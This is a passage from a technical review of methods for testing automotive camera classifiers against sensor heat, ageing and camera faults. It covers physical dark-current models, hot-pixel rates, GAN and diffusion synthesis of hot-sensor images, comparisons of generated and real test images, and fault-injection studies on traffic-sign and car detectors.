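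Heat also changes the transistors. With BSIM4's default settings, warming a transistor from 25 to 95 °C lowers its electron mobility by about 27% and its switch-on voltage by about 26 millivolts. The picture changes much less, because the gain of the transistor that passes on a pixel's voltage depends mainly on ratios of transistor properties, so most of the change cancels. This fits the drift of about 1% that Abarca and Theuwissen measured in their amplifier. Some of the read noise comes from the random thermal motion of electrons. Kodukula and colleagues give the variance of this noise as proportional to absolute temperature, so its standard deviation grows by only about 11% between 25 and 95 °C. These effects on the picture are small compared with the growth in dark current.

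The models are statistical because no two sensors are identical. Each run of the simulation draws small random deviations for the pixels and transistors to produce one virtual sensor. The engineer has to keep these deviations fixed across that sensor's frames and draw new random noise for each frame. Redrawing the deviations as well would turn fixed speckle into flicker, which a system that combines several frames could average away.

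Finally, the altered values go back through the ISP, with the corner's gain and colour settings, and then to the detector. Each nominal image has an exact counterpart at the corner, so any difference between the detector's outputs for the two must come from the simulated hardware. Real photographs taken hours apart with a cold and a hot camera would also differ in light and traffic.

The detector in this work was very probably a cascade. The chapter cites Viola and Jones's original cascade detector. Yu and Li's follow-up on learned image synthesis, *Intelligent Corner Synthesis via Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks for Efficient Validation*, tested a cascade on stop signs.

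### Defective pixels in an old sensor

When a particle from a cosmic-ray shower strikes the sensor, it can knock a silicon atom out of its place in the crystal. The damaged spot leaks charge from then on, and the pixel becomes a *hot pixel*, which reads too bright in every picture. The extra reading has a part that grows with exposure time and often a constant part as well:

extra reading = offset + slope × exposure time

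Meneses (2021), in *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?*, gives an example of a hot pixel with an offset of 0.10 and a slope of 1.86 per second, on a scale where 1 is a full pixel. Without any light, this pixel fills up in half a second. In a car's 20-millisecond exposure it reads about 0.14 too high, and nearly three-quarters of that is the offset. A simulation that modelled only the pixel's high dark current would make this defect much too faint.

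Hot pixels accumulate at a fairly steady rate. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects based on pixel size*, counted them in cameras ranging from mobile phones to professional models. Their numbers grew in proportion to sensor area, rose steeply as pixels became smaller, and increased with the square root of the ISO setting. A 2016 update by the same group, which Meneses reports, gives this formula for CMOS sensors, the type used in cars:

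new hot pixels per year per mm² = 10^(−1.12) × w^(−3.15) × ISO^0.522

Here w is the width of a pixel in micrometres. Halving the width multiplies the density by almost nine. A higher ISO setting makes weak defects bright enough to count, but does no damage itself.

A car camera with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, each 3 micrometres wide, has a sensor of 18.7 mm². At ISO 400 the formula gives 0.076 × 0.0314 × 22.8 = 0.054 new hot pixels per mm² per year. That is about one a year for the whole sensor and 15 over a 15-year service life. The table also covers two other ISO settings and an 8-megapixel sensor with smaller pixels.

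| Sensor | ISO | New hot pixels per year | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 megapixels, 3 µm | 100 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 2 megapixels, 3 µm | 400 | 1.0 | 15 |
| 2 megapixels, 3 µm | 1,600 | 2.1 | 31 |
| 8 megapixels, 2.1 µm | 400 | 6.1 | 92 |

These estimates are rough. Meneses gives error bounds for the three constants in an earlier version of the formula, which yields almost the same result. If the errors are independent, the 15 defects could be from 7 to 34, although errors in a fitted curve usually partly cancel.

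Fifteen defects among two million pixels are unlikely to matter much on their own. If a stop sign covers 20 × 20 pixels, the chance that any of them falls on it is about 0.3%, and the sign's image moves across the sensor as the car approaches while the defects stay in the same place. Meneses did not test a driving system but suggests that hot pixels could make self-driving cars less reliable, because some manufacturers want their cars to last 20 years.

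The ISP makes each defect larger. With the simplest method of filling in colours, a pixel under a red filter that reads 100 levels too high also raises the red values of its four nearest neighbours by 50 and of its four diagonal neighbours by 25, leaving a coloured spot of nine pixels in the finished picture. Two defects close together do more damage, and both Meneses and *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage* (2019) examine how often a pair falls within a 5 × 5 block. The chance that any two defects lie within two pixels of each other is about 0.1% for the 2-megapixel sensor with 15 defects and about 1% for the 8-megapixel sensor with 92. Many ISPs also look for isolated bright pixels and replace them with an average of their neighbours. If the real camera does this, the simulation needs to do it too, or it will exaggerate the effect of age.

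The formula contains no temperature term, and the group photographed some of its phones inside a refrigerator, so it doesn't show how an old sensor behaves when hot. Dark current from flaws in the crystal grows roughly 128-fold between 25 and 95 °C. A damaged pixel that leaks 500 electrons per second at 25 °C adds 10 electrons to a 20-millisecond exposure, which is barely noticeable. At 95 °C it adds about 1,280, far more than the 100-electron signal around it. Many defects too weak to count at room temperature would also become visible. An engineer who adds 15 hot pixels to simulate age, and separately adds uniform dark current to simulate heat, will underestimate the defects at the hot, old corner.

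### A neural network inside the sensor

Some designers want to run the classifier itself in layers stacked beneath the pixels. *3-D Stacked Image Sensor With Deep Neural Network Computation* (Amir et al., 2018) describes a design for such a chip, Neurosensor, which stacks layers for pixels, read-out circuits, memory and computing.

They chained together three simulations, which calculated the network's power consumption, the resulting pixel temperature, and then the noise in the image. They found that running the network in the stack can warm the pixels enough to add noise and lower the network's classification accuracy. This result concerns a neural network, unlike the cascade work, but it comes entirely from simulation.

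The thermal resistances in Kodukula and colleagues' model imply that each watt used in the stack eventually warms the pixels by about 29 °C. If dark current doubles every 7 °C, one watt multiplies it by about 18. This warming adds to any heat from the windscreen and the sun, so a test at the highest outside temperature with the processor idle would miss the worst case.

A designer can reduce the heat by running only part of the network in the sensor. Amir and colleagues found that the most energy-efficient number of layers to run there depends on the network and on the speed of the link to the rest of the system. It is often better to run only the early layers, which extract features from the image, and leave the rest to another chip. Their best configurations were up to 90 times as energy-efficient as the baseline. A later paper, *J3DAI* (Tain, Millet and colleagues, 2025), describes a small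 neural-network accelerator for a three-layer image sensor.

### Starting from a simulated scene

Images can also be simulated without recordings. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024) calculates the light in an artificial road scene, then passes it through a model of the lens and sensor. Its open collection has 2,000 scenes, mostly of country roads, with labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and deer.

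For each scene they traced the light from the sky, headlights, streetlights and remaining sources separately, at many wavelengths. Light from separate sources simply adds up, so a weighted sum gives the scene at any time of day:

total light = w₁ × sky + w₂ × headlights + w₃ × streetlights + w₄ × other sources

Lowering w₁ changes the scene from day to night without repeating the slow ray tracing. The lens model then spreads some light from bright lamps across the picture, as dust and scratches do on a real lens, and the sensor model converts the result into voltages and then digital values.

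This route suits hardware corners because the scene contains no noise from an earlier camera and testers don't have to undo an ISP's processing. It also covers night driving, where heat does most harm. According to Liu and colleagues, a pixel 1 to 3 micrometres wide collects only a few dozen photons in large parts of a night scene during a 16-millisecond exposure. In the same time, the example pixel at 95 °C would collect about 82 dark electrons, more than its signal.

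The ISETHDR experiments compare sensor designs for scenes with extreme contrast. An earlier version of the software shows how a study could extend to temperature. In *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2019) compared two simulated sensors of the same size, one with 3-micrometre pixels and one with 6-micrometre pixels. They trained the neural detector Faster R-CNN on 8,000 real driving images and tested it on 1,500 simulated daytime images. Detection was equally good with both sensors up to about 40 metres. Beyond that, the system could detect objects about 5 metres further away with the smaller pixels at the same precision.

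Both simulated sensors had a dark signal of 1 millivolt per second and a read noise of 1 millivolt. Over one frame of 1/60 second, the dark signal adds a negligible 0.017 millivolts. At 95 °C, the 7 °C rule predicts a 1,024-fold increase, to about 17 millivolts per frame. To test the effect of temperature, engineers would need to change a few parameters and run the detector again. They should compare the hot and nominal results on the same artificial scenes, because a detector trained on real photographs may also make mistakes caused by the computer graphics.

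### When the circuit model is wrong

In every method in this section, an error in the circuit model leads to an error in the verdict. One example is an error in the doubling interval, the temperature rise that doubles the dark current. Suppose that a classifier becomes unacceptable when the signal-to-noise ratio of a 100-electron signal falls below 5. The example pixel, with its read noise of 3 electrons, reaches that limit at 291 dark electrons, about 2,900 times the number at 25 °C. The temperature at which the classifier fails then depends entirely on the doubling interval.

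| Dark current doubles every | Classifier fails at | Verdict for a pixel limit of 105 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 83 °C | fails |
| 7 °C | 106 °C | passes by 1 °C |
| 8.3 °C | 121 °C | passes |
| 10 °C | 140 °C | passes |

All four intervals are plausible for a real sensor, and the classifier is the same in every row. Simulating more images would not help, because it reduces random error but does not correct a wrong sensor model. Engineers can at least repeat the test with the uncertain values at each end of their plausible range. If the verdict changes, they need to measure the sensor before they trust either result.

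There is little evidence from real hot or aged hardware, and each study checks only part of the simulation. Kodukula and colleagues compared their thermal model with measurements on a real image sensor and found a difference of 0.1%, which supports the predicted temperatures but gives little information about a classifier's errors. Other researchers checked the sensor models behind ISETHDR in the laboratory, and Liu, Shah and Wandell compared simulated night scenes with photographs from a Google Pixel 4a phone. Judged by eye, the glare and the saturated areas looked very similar at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds, but the comparison did not test the effects of heat. Hospach and colleagues compared a recogniser's errors on real and simulated images, but only for a change of camera.

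Yu and Li themselves later wrote that physical models, including the 2017 one, "may not be highly accurate in practice". But the hot images they used as the standard for their learned generator also came from a physical model, so agreement with those images cannot show that either method matches a real hot camera.

Engineers can easily check the dark-current part of a model by covering the lens, warming the camera in steps and comparing the real dark frames with simulated ones. The two sets should match in average level, random noise and number of hot pixels. This check can't reveal effects that the model leaves out, and a model of the sensor's circuits leaves out the lens. In *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance*, Pandey, Kühn and colleagues (2025) count loss of focus, through ageing or changing temperature, among the main reasons for degraded camera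 data. They tested its effect on several pre-trained object detectors, mostly convolutional neural networks. A classifier could therefore pass a test with a simulated hot camera in perfect focus but fail with the real one.

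## Learning to generate images from a hot sensor

A learned generator learns the differences between example images from hot and cool cameras, so it does not need an equation for each effect of heat, as a circuit model does. Engineers can then use it to make their existing labelled recordings look as if they came from a hot camera. Yu and Li trained such a generator for high temperature in 2018. Their method does not need pictures of the same scene from both a hot and a cool camera, which would be almost impossible to take from a moving car.

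### Two generators and two discriminators

Yu and Li used CycleGAN, a cycle-consistent generative adversarial network. Other researchers had published it the year before as a general way to convert one kind of image into another. It consists of four neural networks. The forward generator F turns a room-temperature image x into a hot one, and the backward generator B turns a hot image y into a room-temperature one. Each generator has a discriminator D, which scores images of the kind its generator produces. A score of 1 means the image is real, and a score of 0 means it is generated.

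Yu (2022), in *Synthetic Imagery Data Generation for Training and Testing Deep Learning Models*, a doctoral thesis, gives the formulas. The loss for each discriminator is:

discriminator loss = E[(1 − D(real))²] + E[D(generated)²]

E is the average over images. If the discriminator gives real images a score of 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, its loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If the generator improves until its images score 0.8, the loss rises to 0.65. Training adjusts the discriminators to lower this loss and the generators to raise it, so both improve.

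This competition only makes the output look like a hot image of some kind. A generator could achieve that by turning every input into the same convincing picture, a failure called *mode collapse*. The cycle loss discourages it:

cycle loss = E[‖x − B(F(x))‖] + E[‖y − F(B(y))‖]

The double bars denote the size of the difference between two images. An image that goes through both generators should come back unchanged. If F turned two different road scenes into the same hot picture, B could not recover both, and the cycle loss would be high. The engineer chooses a weight that sets how much the cycle loss counts relative to the competition.

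When the hot images come from a real camera, unpaired training makes the generator learn any consistent difference between the two collections, whether or not heat caused it. If engineers recorded all the hot images on sunny afternoons, the generator might learn to add hard shadows as well as noise. Yu and Li avoided this problem because their "real" hot images came from a physical model applied to ordinary photographs.

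### The stop-sign experiment

The photographs came from Belgian and German traffic-sign collections. Yu and Li trained the networks for 11.5 hours on 2,000 room-temperature and 2,000 hot images, then used the forward generator to produce 162,000 synthetic hot images. The noise in these had the same mosaic-like look as the noise in the hot images from the physical model.

They then tested a stop-sign detector on three sets of hot images. The reference set had 164,000 images from the physical model. The small set had 2,000 of these, to represent what a company might manage to collect. The hybrid set had the same 2,000 plus the 162,000 synthetic images. Each synthetic image had a counterpart in the reference set, made from the same photograph.

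The detector was a three-stage cascade, not a neural network. For each stage, the table shows what share of the image blocks that reached it passed, counting only blocks without a stop sign.

| Test set | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Overall false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (164,000) | 14.67% | 6.42% | 5.85% | 5.51 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Small (2,000) | 5.60% | 8.57% | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid (2,000 + 162,000 synthetic) | 14.76% | 5.27% | 4.78% | 3.72 × 10⁻⁴ |

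The overall false-positive rate is the product of the rates at the three stages. The hybrid set gives a far better estimate than the small set, which wrongly gives a rate of zero, but it understates the rate by about a third. If the detector checked 10,000 blocks in a picture, it would produce 5.5 false positives at the reference rate and 3.7 at the hybrid rate.

According to the paper's abstract, the method reduces the validation error "by up to 100×". That figure applies only to the first stage, where the error is 9.07 percentage points with the small set and 0.09 with the hybrid set. The ratio is so large mainly because the hybrid error happens to be almost zero. If that error were 0.2 points larger, the improvement would be 31-fold. The improvement is 1.9-fold at the second stage, 5.5-fold at the third, and about threefold for the overall rate, which matters most to a driver.

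The hybrid set's errors at the later stages are probably not due to chance. Even if only a third of the 164,000 images lacked a stop sign, more than 7,000 of them would have reached the second stage, and random variation would be around 0.3 points, compared with the actual difference of 1.15 points. The later stages receive only the blocks that most resemble a stop sign, and the synthetic versions of these were apparently easier to reject.

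### What the small set's zero means

Yu and Li do not give the number of images without a stop sign (negatives) in the small set, but the published percentages narrow it down to three possibilities. If each image counts once, at most 2,000 × 5.60% = 112 negatives can have passed the first stage. With denominators up to 112, only 3/35, 6/70 and 9/105 round to the second-stage rate of 8.57%. All three fit the first-stage rate of 5.60%, as 35 of 625, 70 of 1,250 or 105 of 1,875. So only 3, 6 or 9 negatives reached the third stage.

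With so few negatives, a result of zero is unsurprising. If each had a 5.85% chance of passing, as in the reference set, the chance that none would pass is 83% for three negatives, 70% for six and 58% for nine. The zero is therefore weak evidence about the third stage, and any method that gave a rough non-zero estimate would have improved on it.

The small set's first-stage error is harder to explain by chance. With 625 negatives, the measured rate would typically differ from a true rate of 14.67% by 1.4 points, not 9. The detector's thresholds may be part of the reason. Yu chose them separately for each test set, so that 97.5%, 97.5% and 98.5% of the stop signs in that set passed the three stages respectively. A threshold based on a small sample of stop signs can be too high or too low, which changes the false-positive rate.

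This choice also fixed the overall true-positive rate at 93.64% in all three sets. The experiment therefore cannot show whether heat makes the detector miss more stop signs, which is usually the more dangerous error at a junction, or whether synthetic images would reveal such an increase.

The generator would be useful in practice for a real hot camera that has no good physical model, but Yu and Li did not test that case. Their hot images came from a physical model, and an engineer who had that model would not need the generator.

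### One generator for many conditions

A CycleGAN converts images to a single condition, so a test at 60, 80 and 95 °C would need three of them, each with its own training images. Yu and Li (2023), in *Data-Driven Parameterized Corner Synthesis for Efficient Validation of Perception Systems*, replaced this with a parameterised version, PCGAN, in which the condition is adjustable. It has one generator G and one discriminator. The generator receives an image and the condition q that the engineer wants. If the original image was taken at condition p, training enforces two rules:

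G(G(x, q), p) ≈ x

G(x, p) ≈ x

The first is the cycle rule again, under which converting an image to the new condition and back should restore the original. The second is that converting an image to the condition it already has should leave it unchanged.

They tested PCGAN on light level instead of temperature. They trained it on 201,000 images taken in varied real-world light, used it to convert the images to low light, and ran a stop-sign detector on the results. Yu's thesis reports these rates:

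| Test images | Stop signs found | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Low light, reference | 87% | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Low light, generated | 88% | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

This is better evidence than the heat experiment because the true-positive rate could vary. Misses rose from 2% to 13% in the reference images, and the generated images gave a miss rate of 12%. The generated images understated the false-positive rate by 15%.

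However, it is unclear where the reference images came from. Yu calls them real images collected in low light that correspond to the originals. Photographing 201,000 road scenes again in the dark would be very difficult, and the thesis also uses "real" for the hot images from the physical model, so the low-light images may have been computed too. A PCGAN for temperature would let engineers raise the heat gradually until a classifier fails, but only if they had images from a camera at many recorded temperatures.

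### Whether the generated noise is right

Heat mostly adds random noise, which CycleGAN is poorly suited to model. One clean picture corresponds to many noisy ones, but the generators described above have no random input, so they always give the same output for the same picture. On the backward path, the cycle loss also requires F to restore exactly the noise that B removed from a hot image, which is possible only if B leaves some trace of that noise in its clean-looking output.

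Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found such traces in a CycleGAN that converted aerial photographs into maps and back. In one example, black dots on a white roof disappeared from the map, where the roof was plain grey, but reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. The forward generator had stored the dots in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal. Compressing the map as a JPEG ruined the reconstruction, as did adding noise of only about 3 brightness levels out of 256.

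A low cycle loss is therefore weak evidence that a generated image is correct. The problem is more serious for a hot sensor than for a map, because sensor noise is also faint and fine-grained. A code hidden in the simulated noise could make that noise depend on the scene, unlike real dark-current noise. People would be unlikely to notice the code, but a classifier might respond to it.

Newer generators use diffusion, in which a network starts from pure random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Lu, Achddou and Süsstrunk (2025), in *Noise Synthesis for Low-Light Image Denoising with Diffusion Models*, trained one to produce the noise of a real camera in the dark, and found that the usual settings produce too little of it. A network trained to minimise squared error outputs an average of the possible answers, and averages vary less than the answers themselves. If the true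 noise has variance V and the last step still contains artificial noise of variance W, then under a simplifying assumption about the shape of the noise:

variance of the generated noise = V² / (V + W)

The example pixel at 95 °C has a variance of 111 from dark current and readout together. With W = 20, the generator would produce a variance of 94, about 15% too low, which would make a classifier test too lenient. Lu and colleagues reduced this error by making the last steps less noisy. They also gave the network the ISO setting, and each pixel's position so that it could reproduce patterns fixed to the sensor.

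They judged each source of noise by using it to train a program that cleans up dark photographs. The table gives the quality of the cleaned photographs in decibels, where higher is better. The ratio is the clean photograph's exposure divided by the dark one's.

| Source of training noise | Same collection, ratio 100 | Same collection, ratio 300 | Second collection, ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real noisy and clean pairs | 42.40 | 36.95 | 41.04 |
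| Calibrated physical model | 41.21 | 35.35 | 43.20 |
| Photon-noise formula plus adversarial network | 39.93 | 32.50 | 40.99 |
| Diffusion model | 42.55 | 37.24 | 41.36 |

The adversarial network did worse than the calibrated physical model in all three cases. The diffusion model was best on the collection its training images came from, but did worse than the physical model in the hardest test on the other collection. Lu and colleagues did not vary temperature or test a classifier, but their results give no reason to prefer an adversarial network where a calibrated model is available.

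Engineers can also record part of the noise instead of calculating or learning it. *SNIC* (2025) describes adding calibrated photon noise and dark frames, which are pictures taken without light, to clean raw images. The dark frames made the synthetic images more realistic for iPhone cameras but had no measurable benefit for Sony cameras. For a hot camera, the dark frames would come from the covered-lens measurements that engineers also need to check a circuit model. They would include the sensor's actual hot pixels.

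### Generated images as test evidence

Other researchers have directly compared generated test images with real ones, mostly for weather, darkness or new scenery. None of the comparisons below involves a hot sensor, but they show several ways a convincing image can give a wrong test result.

An overall score can be right by accident. In *Reliability of GAN Generated Data to Train and Validate Perception Systems*, Xu, Souly and Brahma used CycleGAN to turn daytime motorway images into night ones. They ran YOLOv5, a neural object detector trained only on daytime images, on 149 real and 149 generated night images and measured its mean average precision. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more objects with fewer false positives.

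| Object | Real night | Generated night |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0.189 | 0.392 |
| Lorries and buses | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Motorcycles | 0.294 | 0.119 |
| All | 0.205 | 0.188 |

The overall scores are close only because the errors for different kinds of object cancel out. The generated images made cars look twice as easy to detect as they were, and large vehicles less than half as easy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the different mix of objects in the two sets. The real night pictures showed other scenes, and there were only 12 motorcycles in one set and 21 in the other. They call the results inconclusive on whether generated images can measure performance. The generated images did reveal one real weakness in the detector, which detected only the lower half of some lorries and labelled it a car. So generated images may be more useful for finding kinds of failure than for estimating how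 often they happen.

The same conversion method can also help with one task and harm another. Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, used CycleGAN to make simulator images look more like the images on which neural driving systems had trained. For lane keeping, conversion lowered the average steering error on simulated images from 0.522 to 0.469, closer to the 0.245 on realistic test images. For car detection, it lowered the precision score on simulated images from 0.0065 to 0.0038, further from the 0.0143 on real images. The car detection result is weak evidence because all three scores are so low.

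Diffusion models and general image editors produce more realistic pictures, but they can change what is in the scene. In Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues' *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), several programs added fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 photographs taken from a car. Three AI models then checked whether each result looked real and kept the scene intact. They accepted 95% of the images from the best editor and 26% from the best rule-based program. Almost all of the rule-based program's rejected images failed because they looked artificial. For two of the leading editors, most rejected images failed only because the scene had changed.

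Changing the scene in an image can make its label wrong. If an editor turns a stop sign into a plain red disc, the classifier is right not to report a stop sign, but the test counts a miss. Adding calculated noise to raw sensor values cannot cause this error. Ruck and colleagues did not check their AI judges against people, and the judges often disagreed with one another. Such judges would also be of little use for images from a hot sensor, because they would probably fail to detect noise with 15% too little variance.

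Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, tested an automatic check for changed scenes. It outlines the road before and after editing and rejects the image if the outlines differ too much. They compared its results with people's judgements on 87 pairs of images and reported that it wrongly accepted 3%. That is 3 of all 87 pairs, but people had judged only 23 pairs invalid, so the check accepted 13% of the invalid pairs. It also compares only the road, so it would not detect a missing sign.

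A high failure count does not prove that a test is good. In driving tests by Baresi and colleagues, the image-editing method that people rated least realistic caused the most failures. In the least familiar conditions, it made one neural steering system leave its lane 66 times, compared with 7 for a more realistic method. Baresi and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic images may have misled the system, though the images were also further from its training data. Some of those failures might never happen on a real road.

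If engineers only want to choose the better of two classifiers, the generated images have to rank the classifiers correctly but need not give the right error rates. Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on drone images in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* In a road-debris detection test, generated images ranked four systems in the same order as real ones, but the scores were wrong, mainly because of false positives. One system produced 1.9 false positives per real image and 10.2 per generated image, while it found about as many true objects in both. In a second test, with different detectors and images, the detector that came first on real images came last on generated ones, although the two sets also showed different kinds of scene. Zhi and colleagues conclude that generated images should complement real ones, and that developers have to check whether they are valid for each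 task and group of models.

For a hot camera, this means labelling a few hundred real hot images and keeping them out of the generator's training. Engineers can then generate hot versions of cool pictures with a similar mix of scenes, run the classifier on the real and generated hot images, and compare misses and false positives for each class of object. Yu and Li's generator needed 2,000 hot images anyway, so the main extra work is the labelling.

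## Injecting camera faults into existing images

Engineers can also test a classifier without a circuit model or a trained generator by altering stored pictures, a method called *software fault injection*. They first run the classifier on the original pictures. Then they apply the same kind of alteration to every picture, such as blackening 200 pixels or adding random noise, run the classifier again and compare the two sets of predictions. The labels stay valid as long as the object remains recognisable. A short program can produce dozens of faults from any public image collection, but the altered pictures are not guaranteed to look like the output of a real faulty camera.

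### A catalogue of camera failures

*RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2022) catalogues faults to inject. Ceccarelli and Secci used failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part of a product can fail and what would follow. Their catalogue assigns each fault to a component, unlike the broader list of camera noise factors.

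| Component | Examples of faults |
|---|---|
| Lens | blur, wrong brightness, scratches, dirt, rain, ice, condensation, flare |
| Colour filter | loss of colour |
| Image sensor | dead pixels, banding (faint stripes), dust spots |
| ISP | no noise reduction, no sharpening, colours not filled in |

Ceccarelli and Secci did not rank the failures by risk, the usual last step of such an analysis, because they had no data for it. Their catalogue's entry for heat covers damage, such as lubricant evaporating from the lens mechanism, but not dark current. They did not inject heat damage because it has no single effect on the picture. The catalogue has no entry for incorrect white balance.

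They applied 130 variants of the other faults to street scenes from KITTI, a dataset recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany, and ran six neural car detectors on the altered images. They scored each detector by its average precision, which is precision (the share of reported cars that are real) averaged over 40 levels of recall (the share of real cars that the detector finds).

| Injected fault | Detector | Score before | Score after |
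|---|---|---|---|
| 500 dead pixels | ResNet50 | 88% | 84% |
| Banding | ResNet50 | 88% | 84% |
| Flare | FastBox | 87% | 60% |
| Flare | SqueezeDet+ | 89% | 57% |

The losses from dead pixels and banding were the largest for any of the six detectors. Noise lowered the scores steadily as its strength increased. Removing all colour lowered them much more, and the four single-camera detectors fell below 10%. None of them had been trained on pictures with altered colours.

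Some bad scores came from the injection program itself. When Ceccarelli and Secci simulated an ISP that fails to fill in the missing colours, their program also enlarged the picture. Some detectors could not process the larger pictures, and several scored zero. A sudden collapse is therefore worth checking for such causes before it is attributed to the camera fault.

### Faults in a simulated car

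Ceccarelli and Secci also injected 17 of the faults into the camera of a simulated car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A neural network received each picture and the car's speed, and output five points on the road for the car to follow. The car made 150 trips with each fault and 150 with clean pictures, 2,700 in total. A trip failed if the car hit something or ran out of time.

The car had 4 collisions with clean pictures, 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with banding. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Black pictures, strong blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens did the most harm. Even with black pictures the car completed some trips, because it drove blindly along a straight, empty road.

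Most collisions happened on turns, while the network could usually still avoid a vehicle directly ahead. In a few cases the car stopped for another vehicle and never set off again, so the trip failed without a collision. Ranking the faults by collisions alone would give a different order from ranking them by completed trips. The network had trained on pictures with missing pixels, blur, noise and altered colours, so a network without such training might do worse.

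### Traffic signs in one frame and in several

In *Robust Traffic Sign Recognition Against Camera Failures*, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2022) injected 13 of these faults, in 103 variants, into three public collections of traffic sign images. They tested the neural classifiers AlexNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV2. Each image showed a single sign, which the classifier had to put into one of eight or nine broad groups, such as blue rectangular signs. This task is easier than finding a sign in a street scene or reading a speed limit.

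On clean single frames, the best accuracy was 99.35% for the German collection, 99.72% for the Belgian and 96.03% for the Italian. Banding lowered the German figure by 3.1 to 4.7 percentage points, depending on the variant. Blurred colour fringes, which appear when the ISP fails to correct the lens, had little effect. Broken lenses, ice, wrong brightness and noise did the most harm. For each fault, Atif and colleagues report the drop for whichever network did best, so a manufacturer that must choose one network in advance could see larger drops.

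A car photographs a sign many times as it approaches, so the researchers also tested groups of three frames. A network classified each frame separately, and a second, simpler program combined the three sets of class probabilities into one answer. This raised the best accuracy on clean pictures to 100% in all three collections. In the German collection, accuracy also stayed at 100% with blur, colour fringes, condensation, dead pixels, dirt or colours that the ISP had not filled in.

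Using three frames brought no significant improvement against broken lenses, ice, wrong brightness or noise. Of these faults, noise is the most relevant to a hot sensor. Averaging three frames before classification would cut independent noise by a factor of about 1.7, but this system classified each frame first and then combined the answers. If noise makes all three answers unreliable, combining them can do little to correct the error.

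### Training on altered pictures

A year later, Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues added altered images to the training set (*Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, 2023). They used the same image collections, networks and 13 types of fault.

| Test pictures | Accuracy with ordinary training | Accuracy with altered pictures added |
|---|---|---|
| German, clean | 99.4% | 100% |
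| Italian, clean | 96.0% | 99.2% |
| Belgian, clean | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Italian, worst variant of dirt (MobileNetV2) | 74% | 96% |

For the dirt result, only pictures with dirt were added to the training data, while the other rows used all 13 faults. In the German collection, moderate noise reduced an ordinary InceptionV3 to random guessing, or about 12.5% accuracy with eight groups. Networks trained on altered pictures stayed above 90% until the noise was considerably stronger. Ordinary networks worked at brightness between 0.3 and 1.5 times normal but failed badly outside that range. Training on altered pictures largely fixed the failures on dark pictures, but very bright ones remained difficult in the Italian and Belgian collections. The worst variant of ice still lowered accuracy on the Italian signs to 89.4%.

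Atif and colleagues also trained MobileNetV2 on one fault at a time. For 12 of the 13 faults, the greatest gain came from training on the same fault. The exception was condensation, where training on broken-lens images helped more. A manufacturer that wants a classifier to tolerate heat should therefore include realistic heat noise in the training set rather than rely on images with rain and dirt.

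These gains are probably larger than a manufacturer would see on the road. The altered test pictures showed new signs but used the same 103 alterations as the training pictures, including the same photographs of ice and dirt laid over the signs. A real windscreen would have patterns that the network had never seen. The improvement on clean pictures is also hard to attribute to the faults, because the networks trained with them took about 104 times as many training steps as the ordinary ones. Their training set had 104 versions of every picture, and all the networks went through their training sets ten times.

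### White-balance errors

The 13 faults do not include a wrong white balance, although it is one of the easiest hardware conditions to simulate. Suppose a grey road surface gives raw red, green and blue readings of (0.40, 0.50, 0.25), on a scale where 1 is a saturated pixel. The correct gains of 1.25, 1 and 2 turn these into (0.50, 0.50, 0.50), a neutral grey. If the red gain is 20% too high and the blue gain 20% too low, the gains are 1.5 and 1.6, and the road becomes (0.60, 0.50, 0.40), which has an orange cast.

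The error also destroys information in bright areas. A pale surface with raw values of (0.72, 0.90, 0.45) should become (0.90, 0.90, 0.90), but the wrong gains give (1.08, 0.90, 0.72), and the ISP clips the red value to 1. If a later program divides out the two gain errors, it gets (0.83, 0.90, 0.90), which is slightly blue-green.

To judge whether such an error is realistic, engineers can compare it with the measured errors of automatic white balance. Researchers treat the true colour of the light and the camera's estimate of it as two arrows, a and b, and measure the angle between them:

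cos(error) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Each arrow consists of the inverses of the gains. In the example, a is (0.80, 1, 0.50), b is (0.67, 1, 0.63), and the angle between them is 7.6 degrees. *Time-Aware Auto White Balance in Mobile Photography* (2025) compares six methods on one collection of photographs. Their average errors ranged from 1.1 to 3.7 degrees across all pictures, and from 5.5 to 17.2 degrees in the worst 5%. An error of 7.6 degrees is therefore unusual but plausible for ordinary photography, though a car camera may do better or worse.

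In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) found that strong colour casts from wrong white balance made neural networks worse at classifying and segmenting images. They proposed training networks on images with realistic white-balance errors, and correcting an image's white balance before the network processes it.

A later comparison, *Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models* (2025), tested programs that work out the lighting of a scene from a photograph. Correcting the white balance of the test pictures gave the best results, while altering colours during training made the colour errors worse. But these programs have to estimate the colour of the light, so a network that learns to ignore colour casts will do badly, whereas a sign classifier can safely ignore a moderate cast. For a car, it would be sensible to test both remedies on the same pictures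 and to include correctly balanced ones, since a correction program can also make mistakes.

### Altering raw data instead of finished pictures

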